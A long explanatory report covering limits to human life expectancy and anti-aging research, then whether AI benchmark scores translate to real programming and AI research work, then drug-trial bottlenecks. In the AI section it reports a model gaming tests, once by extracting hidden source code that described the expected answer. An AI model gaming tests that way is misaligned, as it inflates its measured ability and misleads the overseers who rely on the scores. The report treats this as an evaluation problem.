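Olshansky and his colleagues also calculated that adding one year to the life expectancy of Japanese men, from 82 to 83, would require death rates to fall by 9.5% at all ages. For Japanese women, going from 88 to 89, they calculated a fall of 20.3%. The figure for men is the safer guide because it roughly fits the Gompertz law, under which a fall of 8.3% makes up for one year of aging. The figure for women is hard to explain, because under the same law a fall of 20.3% would add about 2.6 years. It would add only one year if the risk of death doubled every three years of age instead of every eight.

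Even by that figure, an extra year of life expectancy now requires a larger cut in death rates than it once did. Lower death rates used to save many children, who had most of their lives ahead of them, but now they mostly save people who are already old. In these ten populations, preventing every death before the age of 50 would add only 1 to 1.5 years to life expectancy.

### Why curing one disease adds so little

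Olshansky compares treating diseases one at a time to Whac-a-Mole, the arcade game in which the player hits one mole and another pops up. In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, he said that the longer people live, the more moles appear and the faster they come.

A perfect cure for a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every adult age adds only about three years and four months to the average life. The quarter of people the disease would have killed die of something else, on average about 13 years later, and everyone else gains nothing. The survivors gain so little because most of them are old when the cure saves them. If the disease were cancer, for example, their risk of dying from heart disease, a stroke or dementia would already be high and would keep doubling.

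In general, if cures prevent a share *s* of deaths at every age, the Gompertz law implies that they add

8 × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*))

years to the average life.

| Share of deaths prevented at every age | Years added |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 85% | 22 |
| 95% | 35 |

For Japanese women's life expectancy to rise 22 years to 110, cures would have to prevent about 85% of their deaths. Olshansky and his colleagues likewise concluded that doctors would have to eliminate most of today's major causes of death to reach that average.

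The formula is approximate. It assumes that people saved from cancer are otherwise as healthy as everyone else, although many of them smoked. On the other hand, cancer causes a larger share of deaths at 60 than at 95, and younger patients would gain much more than 13 years. Neither correction would raise the estimated gain from three years to thirty.

The researchers also described what an average lifespan of 110 might look like. About 70% of Japanese women would live to 100, one in five would pass 120, and 6% would reach 150. Olshansky hoped readers would find this ridiculous. But an average of 110 doesn't require anyone to live to 150. The 150-year-olds come from an assumption about how the extra years would be distributed. If cures instead prevented 85% of deaths at every age, the pattern of deaths would shift 22 years later, and reaching 150 would be as rare as reaching 128 is now, which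 nobody has ever done. An average of 110 is still a very distant goal.

### Forecasts for people born since 1939

Olshansky's figures describe single calendar years, so they leave out any fall in death rates during a person's life. If death rates at every age fell by 1.5% a year from 2019 on, about 45% of the girls born that year would live to 100, rather than 5%. But according to the German journal sportärztezeitung, Olshansky and his colleagues think that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to live that long.

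Demographers can avoid the problem by following a cohort, which is everyone born in the same year. For people who are still alive, this requires forecasting the death rates they will face. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to forecast these rates for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries.

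For women born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the country where it was highest rose by about five and a half months with each birth year. If that pace had continued, women born in 1980 would have had a life expectancy of 100. Six forecasting methods all predict slower gains for cohorts born from 1939 to 2000, of two and a half to three and a half months per birth year, a reduction of 37% to 52%. None of these cohorts is predicted to reach an average of 100. The smaller gains would still add 13 to 18 years over the period, so the forecasts don't imply that life expectancy has reached a limit.

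Forecasts of this kind have often been too pessimistic, so Andrade and his colleagues tested five of their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they could check. One popular method had underestimated life expectancy by 2.4 years on average, an error equal to 79% of the shortfall it now predicts. The most accurate method was off by 0.36 years, or 13% of its predicted shortfall. Underestimation could explain part of the predicted slowdown, but probably not all of it.

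Most of the slowdown has already happened. In Switzerland, which the researchers studied in detail, smaller gains among children under five account for 54% of it, and smaller gains among everyone under 20 account for 70%. So few children now die that there is little left to improve. When the researchers assumed that death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast, the average Swiss gain rose from 0.2 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the earlier 0.52. But the decline in child deaths is not evidence either way about whether doctors could keep 90-year-olds alive for longer.

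A study from January 2026 is more optimistic. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, divided 13 Western European countries, with about 400 million people, into 450 regions. Averaged over all the regions, yearly gains fell by about half between the 1990s and 2018–2019, to 55 days for men and 35 for women. The tenth of regions with the highest life expectancy held up better. Their men gained 90 days a year in the 1990s and 77 in the 2010s, while their women gained 60 and then 44. The researchers conclude that human life expectancy has not yet reached its limit. (Carlo Giovanni Camarda worked on both studies, so the disagreement is a friendly one.)

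The paper calls progress in the leading regions "stable", although women's gains there fell by more than a quarter. The leading regions also changed over time. Western inner London rose from 132nd place for men in 2005 to first in 2019, and such a rise can be partly due to healthy, well-paid people moving in. Even a gain of 77 days a year is only 0.21 years, well short of Olshansky's 0.3.

More importantly, the slowdown was concentrated between ages 55 and 74, where the yearly fall in women's risk of death shrank from 2.1% in the 1990s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Between 75 and 84, the risk of death kept falling by about 1.5% a year. The explanations Bonnet and his colleagues offer include smoking, alcohol, poor diet and economic hardship. If they are right, much of Europe's recent slowdown is not due to the biology of old age, and better public health could reverse it. This weakens Olshansky's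 interpretation that people have reached a biological limit. But it doesn't bring radical life extension any closer, because healthier habits would only let more people live as long as the healthiest do now.

### Death rates that meet near 95

The estimate that 45% of girls might reach 100 assumes that death rates at 95 will fall as fast as death rates at 65. Skeptics have good reason to question that assumption. Natalia Gavrilova and Leonid Gavrilov's work on the convergence of death rates suggests that it is wrong. *The Compensation Effect of Mortality* (Gavrilova and Gavrilov, 2025) extended their earlier analysis to United Nations figures for 251 countries and regions from 1980 to 2020.

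Leaving aside accidents and other dangers that do not depend on age, the Gompertz law gives the risk of death at age *x* as

*R* × e^(*αx*),

where *R* sets the starting level and *α* how steeply risk rises. Comparing populations, the researchers found that a lower *R* goes with a higher *α*, according to the rule

ln *R* = ln *M* − *Bα*.

Substituting this into the Gompertz law gives a risk of

*M* × e^(*α*(*x* − *B*)).

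When *x* equals *B*, the exponent is zero and the risk is *M* for any *α*, so every population that follows the rule has the same death rate at age *B*. In the industrialized countries, *B* is about 96, close to the researchers' earlier estimates.

If the annual risk of dying rises from 1% at 65 to about 13% at 95, half of the people alive at 65 die by about 87. If medicine halved their risk at every age, half would live past 94. But if it halved the risk at 65 and left the risk at 95 unchanged, with a steady exponential rise in between, half would die by about 90, a gain of three years instead of seven.

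Critics have called the convergence a statistical artifact. When a line fitted to noisy data is slightly too steep, its starting point comes out too low, so errors alone could make *R* and *α* move in opposite directions. Gavrilova and Gavrilov answer that the pattern is visible without fitting any line. They measured how much death rates differ between populations at each age, relative to the average. Earlier work with the most complete records found the smallest differences at about age 96 or 97.

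This answers the artifact objection well, but it doesn't prove that the age is biologically fixed. Outside the industrialized countries and East Asia, estimates of *B* mostly range from 75 to 90, which the researchers suggest may be due to poor records or harsh living conditions. If living conditions can move the meeting point, medicine might too. Japanese women already depart from the pattern, with exceptionally low death rates at very high ages.

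A few researchers go further and argue for a limit on individual lifespan. In 2016 Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg put the chance that anyone would live past 125 in a given year at less than 1 in 10,000. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, objects that doctors don't treat the oldest people as thoroughly as younger patients. Death certificates often give "old age" as the cause, which he takes to mean that nobody diagnosed the disease. Some of the apparent limit may therefore reflect less thorough treatment. But treating centenarians more thoroughly would still mean treating one disease at a time, which extends younger patients' lives very little.

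### The verdict on de Grey's program

These demographic records aren't direct evidence against Aubrey de Grey's plan to repair seven kinds of damage, because nobody in them received such repairs. Biologists rejected the plan for other reasons. In *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005), 28 specialists in aging objected that none of his proposed therapies had ever extended the life of any organism.

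Some people who signed the statement had high hopes for aging research. One was Leonard Guarente, whom de Grey had named in 2004 among the experts who thought medicine could lengthen human life by about 30%. Another was Steven Austad, who had bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to reach 150 was already alive. Olshansky also signed. The statement therefore shows that de Grey's plan had little support among specialists, not that they thought longer lives were impossible.

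In the same issue, de Grey compared his critics to Lord Kelvin, who declared in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible (*Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*, 2005). He argued that engineering has different goals and methods from science. Just as the parts of a car do not run on their own, a single repair might not lengthen life, because the remaining damage would still kill. This is reasonable up to a point, but engineers test an engine on a bench before they build the car. Similarly, each of de Grey's repairs should at least remove its own kind of damage and improve some bodily function.

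In a competition, the magazine *Technology Review* and the Methuselah Foundation offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that de Grey's program was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy* records that three of the five entries met the rules. In July 2006 the judges, who included the geneticist Craig Venter and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, announced that nobody had won. They considered the entry by Preston Estep and his colleagues the best, and the team received half the money, according to Crabsallover's *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?* (2010). Venter thought that the team had not shown the program to be unworthy of discussion, but that the program's supporters had not made a compelling case for it either.

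Supporters of de Grey have treated this as a victory, but the bar was extraordinarily high. A plan can deserve debate and still be very unlikely to work. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006), the losing team protested that no judge was an expert on aging. They said they had tried to show that the program was pseudoscience, not to prove it wrong, which is extremely difficult when a plan is untested and mixes real science with speculation.

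The most useful example from Estep's team concerns epimutations, changes in the chemical marks that switch genes on and off. De Grey thinks these changes, like mutations in the cell nucleus, matter in aging only when they cause cancer. He had cited a study of mice as evidence that epimutations build up more slowly with age. The team replied that in the study's normal mice, which provided most of the data, the activity of a gene that should have been silent kept rising at every age and in both tissues. It leveled off at the oldest ages only in the mutant mice.

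If Estep's team described the data correctly, de Grey was wrong about the mice. His list of damage could still be complete, because a change can increase with age without doing much harm. But his plan needs a complete list, so he has to show that whatever he leaves out is harmless, while the critics only have to find one important omission.

Some of the hostility came from concern for the field's reputation. In *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006), de Grey acknowledged that colleagues thought his prediction of lifespans of 1,000 years or more endangered the respectability of aging research. That concern may explain the tone of the attacks, but it doesn't answer the objection that the list may be incomplete.

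### No agreement on what aging is

The dispute over the list is part of a larger one. *Applying deductive reasoning and the principles of particle physics to aging research* (2021) reports that researchers disagree on whether aging follows a biological program, what its main mechanisms are, when it begins, and how damage leads to death. *Open problems in ageing science* (2025) ranks unanswered questions by the number of articles about them. The leading questions include why people age at all, with 10,808 articles, and whether any fundamental aging processes exist.

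Researchers once looked for a single cause of aging, such as shortening telomeres or damage from reactive forms of oxygen. Most now accept that several connected processes cause it. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025) compares de Grey's program with its main rival, the "hallmarks of aging", a widely used list of the processes that drive decline. But a list doesn't show which processes cause the others, so researchers can't know which to treat first.

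What causes aging affects which treatments are worth trying. De Grey wants to repair damage, whereas Blagosklonny favors the hyperfunction theory, which holds that the processes that build a young body keep running after growth ends and cause disease. If Blagosklonny is right, a drug that turns down those processes, such as rapamycin, might do more good than repairing damage. If aging has several independent causes, neither approach would be enough.

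*Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* (2025) describes focus groups and a survey of specialists, most of them clinically trained. Of these, 90% agreed that aging is fundamentally biological and 87% that treatments could target its biology. But they also wanted a standard definition of aging. One participant pointed out that researchers cannot agree on how to measure aging unless they agree on what it means.

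Gems, Okholm and Lemoine (2024), in *Inflated expectations*, conclude that the rush to develop anti-aging treatments is premature because the field moved on to treatments before it understood what it was treating. They do not consider money the main obstacle. They describe a conference in Riyadh held by Hevolution, a Saudi foundation that plans to spend about $1 billion a year on aging research, ten times what de Grey once asked for.

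Trial and error is a poor substitute for understanding when each trial takes decades, as it may with human aging unless a reliable biomarker or a very large effect shows the result sooner. A proponent can answer that engineers often succeed without a theory, as the makers of large language models did, but those engineers could measure a model's errors within hours of changing it.

### What past death rates can't rule out

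Olshansky and his colleagues wrote that radical life extension is implausible in this century unless medicine can slow biological aging, and that the limits they found "are not brick walls for longevity". Olshansky supports research on slowing aging, though he values it more for the healthy years it might add than for longer lives.

William Mair, who studies the biology of aging at Harvard, accepts the data but not the gloomier reading of them. In *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024), he points out that nobody used any strategy intended to slow human aging between 1990 and 2019. The data therefore can't show whether such a strategy would work. He worries that people will read the study as proof that ambitious research is pointless and stop funding it. De Grey agrees that only a breakthrough against aging could add more than another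 decade, but he complains that Olshansky's team gives no reason for calling such a breakthrough implausible.

They are right that the study shows only that present medicine will not bring radical life extension, not that new medicine can't. But the fact that new treatments are untested is not evidence that they would work. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*, which supports research into rejuvenation, concedes that nobody knows how effective the first therapies will be. It predicts that an industry that treats the causes of aging will do better over several decades than one that treats the symptoms. That is plausible, but doing better could mean adding five years of life or fifty.

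Austad said in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* that the study changed nothing about his bet with Olshansky. The two had agreed from the start that living to 150 would require a breakthrough in the biology of aging, probably by the middle of this century. Austad still expects that breakthrough, but Olshansky doubts it will come.

How much people now alive would gain from a drug that slows aging depends heavily on how old they are when it arrives. Suppose a drug halved the speed of aging, so that the risk of death doubled every 16 years instead of every eight. For people who started taking it at 40, the median age at death would rise from about 86 to 116. For people who started at 70, it would rise only from 88 to 95, because the drug would not undo the aging that had already happened. If the drug arrived in 2050, someone who is 46 in 2026 would be 70 and would gain about seven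 years. To gain much more, that person would need a treatment that reverses aging.

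## Does success on tests carry over to real work and to AI research?

Forecasts of human-level AI rest mostly on tests, which are useful for forecasting only if higher scores mean better work. Researchers now have some direct evidence about real work, from following thousands of programmers as they adopted AI and from giving AI agents real research questions to answer. The gains they found are large by ordinary standards but much smaller than one would expect from the test scores, and they shrink wherever people must check the AI's work or decide what to do next.

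### What a score leaves out

A typical test task is better specified and easier to score than a typical job. Unlike a model taking METR's tests, an employee often has to find out what a client wants, and a program can't score the result.

A 50% success rate is also low for most employers. Suppose a project has five parts that must all be right, each as long as a model's 50% time horizon. If success on one part doesn't affect the others, the model completes the whole project about 3% of the time. For an even chance, it would have to succeed at each part 87% of the time. But if someone can spot a failure at a glance, the model can try again, and each part takes two attempts on average. Trying again doesn't help with tasks that a model always fails, as GPT-5 did with about a third of those near its horizon. The value of a 50% success rate therefore depends on how much effort it takes to check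 the work, which is close to none in a test.

Another weakness of automatic scoring is that a model can satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating runs.

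| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of between four and five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. The usual rule may be too strict, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, but counting the runs as successes credits it with work it did not do. METR considers none of the three values robust. It judged from other test results that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

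The software around a model can move a score just as far. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 98.6% with OpenAI's features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its 99.9% result also used those features, but at a lower reasoning setting. With the standard software, the model carries forward only the notes it has chosen to keep. OpenAI's features also preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers turned its reasoning setting off, and the runs cost less.

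The standard test may understate what Astra can do at work, because people playing these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and customers can use Astra with the features OpenAI built for it. OpenAI had made the same complaint about an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). But comparing a score that used these features with one that didn't made progress look faster than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% GPT-5.6 Sol had scored using the standard software. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same software, which is still a large gain in a few months.

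Neither score is much evidence of how well AI handles open-ended work. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. There is some evidence that the pattern behind time horizons also holds outside tests. Anthropic's Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude, found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human longer, though this is the company's analysis of its own product.

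### What happened when programmers adopted AI

Programming is the best place to look for gains at work, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. The first careful results conflicted. In some controlled experiments, people finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, but in a randomized trial with early-2025 tools, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used AI.

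He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one company for much longer. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the goal of doubling engineers' productivity within 12 months, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting). The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so the researchers consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

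Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests opened per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase would have happened without AI. To estimate how much, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as the developer used it more.

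That estimate is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and his colleagues think these results are too low because some of AI's effect is mistakenly counted as part of the general trend. The developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so people who were about to become more productive anyway may have used them most. But the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

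Most of the burden fell on reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many changes. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewed most of the pull requests that no human did. AI raised output by 44% in newer projects but by only 12% in projects from before 2022, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

A pull request is only a proposed change. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer,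 and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and his colleagues explain the difference by weak links. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and plenty of one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. Let *c* be the amount of code and *h* the human effort that goes into turning it into a product, with both set to 1 at the start. If the two count equally, this elasticity gives

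output = (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

Skeptics can fairly conclude that even a perfect programming machine would have a limited effect while people do the rest of the job. Proponents answer that people do the stages in *h* only because AI could not yet do them well. Data from the company that He and his colleagues studied partly support this answer. By the end of the study period, AI reviewed about 84% of the company's pull requests, up from 19%, yet developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. However, this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain.

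Software users have benefited even less than the release figures suggest. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps since mid-2025 but no rise in how much people used new apps in their first three months. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The data can't show whether this is because the extra apps are poor or because people need longer to discover them. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

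### How far firms have got

Other industries lag behind programming. The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI, and the share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that rate, half of all firms would use it in a little under five years. Firms that answer yes may use AI for very little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

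These figures fit the view that institutions take decades to absorb a new technology. They are weak evidence about what AI can do, because a firm that has never tried a tool hasn't tested its limits. Proponents also think the most important customers for AI are the companies that build it. These companies can use their own models as soon as they are ready, without a license or a sales pitch, so slow adoption elsewhere need not slow AI research.

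### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern also rests on its own measurements. People set the research priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from close to nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI evidently thinks the help is worth paying for, but the chart doesn't measure the results.

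None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is self-reported too, but a company that wants to impress investors has little reason to understate its progress. METR later found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That speedup is about the same size, though METR compared the company with its own past and not with a company without AI.

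Anthropic has also published much larger numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer added per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They also cite a staff survey from April 2026 in which researchers put their own gain at about fourfold. The eightfold rise is easy to reconcile with a less than twofold gain in research, using a rule called Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

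1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. If writing code took half of the researchers' time and became eight times faster, research as a whole would go 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic itself invokes this law, and says that human review of code is now what holds it back, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The fourfold gain is harder to accept. Cunningham and his colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

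A company can remove this bottleneck by reviewing less code, but that would speed up research only if the unreviewed code worked. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI, and people reviewed these less often than the rest, by a median of about eight percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few heavy users may account for it.

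Code is also the part of research that AI does best. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the rest, using the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and more for running experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

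They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments, which most of the project's collaborators had not expected. Their ideas were sensible and close to those the human researchers had started with. But they dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small and badly chosen tests, and never seriously changed course. When AI reviewers criticized the results, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

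The experiment covered only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own preferred answers. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped lead the project, had also argued in print that AI would change the world slowly. However, they published the reviews and repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. More capable models have come out since.

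Skeptics see this as evidence that AI has automated the part of research that is easy to check, but not the judgment that directs it. Proponents can point out that the AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. If AI can reliably recognize bad research, developers could use its verdicts to train models to do better research. But the AI reviewers might reject almost everything, and the experiment couldn't rule this out because it included no good papers. Proponents can also cite Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. But making good decisions within a project that people have set up may be much easier than running one for six days.

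### When the loop would sustain itself

Walsh and Yampolskiy disagreed about whether diminishing returns would prevent an intelligence explosion. Economists can state the condition for one quite simply for the case in which AI does all the research. Let *Q* be all the research effort so far and *E* the efficiency of the resulting AI, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing power. If

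*E* ∝ *Q*^*r*,

progress accelerates when *r* is greater than 1. In other words, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the efficiency of the AI.

Each doubling of *Q* takes twice as much work as the last. If *r* is 1, the AI is also twice as efficient by then, so every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 1.2, the AI is 2.3 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes 13% less time. If *r* is 0.8, the next doubling takes 15% longer, so progress slows even though machines do all the work.

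Cunningham and his colleagues estimate *r* at about 1, on the boundary, because the efficiency of AI methods and the resources devoted to research have each roughly tripled every year. But people still do much of the research, so improvements in AI only partly translate into more total research effort. The economists calculate that, with *r* at 1, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic's staff were right about their fourfold gain, and if AI had given them no help at the start of that period, each point added about 9%. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required those 16 points to make researchers about nine times as productive.

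*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. Treating the ratio of 9% to 15% as this number gives 0.6. An extra 10% gain in one generation would then bring another 6% in the next and 3.6% in the one after, and the effect would fade. Rapid progress alone can't show whether the number is above 1, since growing investment can also produce rapid progress.

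The conclusion that AI is below the threshold is fragile. In one estimate that Cunningham and his colleagues list, the efficiency of AI methods grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate. On the other hand, halving the staff's fourfold gain, in line with the top of METR's survey, would reduce the calculated gain to only about 4% per point. The economists also think that the gain per point has been rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and that they were least sure how much improvements in AI speed up the discovery of better methods. OpenAI and Anthropic could measure that effect directly but have published little that would help.

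Even a loop that passed the threshold could soon stall for lack of something else that AI research needs, such as computing power for experiments or good data. It could also stall because AI improves only some of the methods involved. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling.

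The acceleration might also be narrow. To keep the loop going, AI only needs to get better at improving AI methods, and computers can check many of the results of that work. Cunningham and his colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than one covering most useful work. They imagine AI solving old problems in mathematics and making breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress stays slow in fields where the work is messier and the results take longer to check.

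## Is intelligence what medical research lacks?

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI could help end all disease, perhaps within about ten years. Like Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a decade, this claim depends on medicine being mainly short of good ideas. Many drug researchers think it has plenty of ideas but lacks quick ways to find out which ones work in people.

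### From target to approval

A drug project usually begins with a target, most often a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, and other researchers test it in cells and animals. Three phases of human trials follow. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then decides whether to approve the drug. According to *Some Aspects and Convergence of Human and Veterinary Drug Repositioning*, the whole process takes 10 to 15 years, a length of time that has barely changed in two decades.

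| Stage | Typical length | Average cost | Share that moves on | Could more thinking shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 3 to 4 years | Varies widely | See next row | Yes, a lot |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1 to 2 years | Varies widely | About 5 in 5,000 reach human trials | Partly |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20 to 100 people | Several months | $25 million | 70% | Very little |
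| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | $59 million | 33% | Very little |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | $255 million | 58% | Very little |
| Review by the regulator | About a year | Small by comparison | Most | Partly |

The trial sizes and lengths come from the FDA, as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The costs are for one drug going through each phase, and come from a study by Joseph DiMasi of Tufts University and his colleagues. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) gives the time needed to find a candidate, and *Clinical Trials in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the figure of 5 in 5,000.

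The phase 3 success rate comes from Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. The FDA's figure is only 25% to 30%, which would mean that about 6% of the drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. Teslo's higher figure is more plausible because 9.6% won approval in the 2006 to 2015 industry data summarized in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*. Phase 2 eliminates the most drugs because it is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients.

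DiMasi and his colleagues estimate that companies spend about $1.4 billion per approved drug, including spending on failures. About $430 million of this is spent before human trials. Adding what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited raises the total to $2.56 billion, so waiting accounts for 45% of it. Other estimates are much lower. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a median of $985 million, based on public data from mostly small and mid-sized companies.

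Failures account for about three quarters of the cost of an approved drug, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. An AI that prevented every failure would therefore cut that cost by about three quarters, but trials of the drugs that work would take as long as before.

### The limit on speed

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including seven years of human trials. If AI made everything else instant, the drug would still take seven years, which is only 1.7 times faster. This is Amdahl's law again, with trials as the bottleneck instead of code review. For a tenfold speed-up, the steps AI can't speed up must take at most 1.2 years in total.

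Amodei answers that trials need not take seven years. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that Teslo discusses, he guessed that they would take about one year once AI designs better drugs. If so, the maximum speed-up would be twelvefold. That is consistent with his forecast of tenfold progress, but the forecast leaves almost no room for longer trials.

Teslo objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even when a drug is good, doctors must still recruit patients, give them the drug and wait for the results. Her example is osteoporosis, a bone disease that mostly affects older women. Researchers can test drugs for it in rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do after menopause. Results in these rats predict human results so well that nearly 84% of phase 3 trials succeed. Yet because fractures are rare, these trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 people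 for three to five years, and they cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

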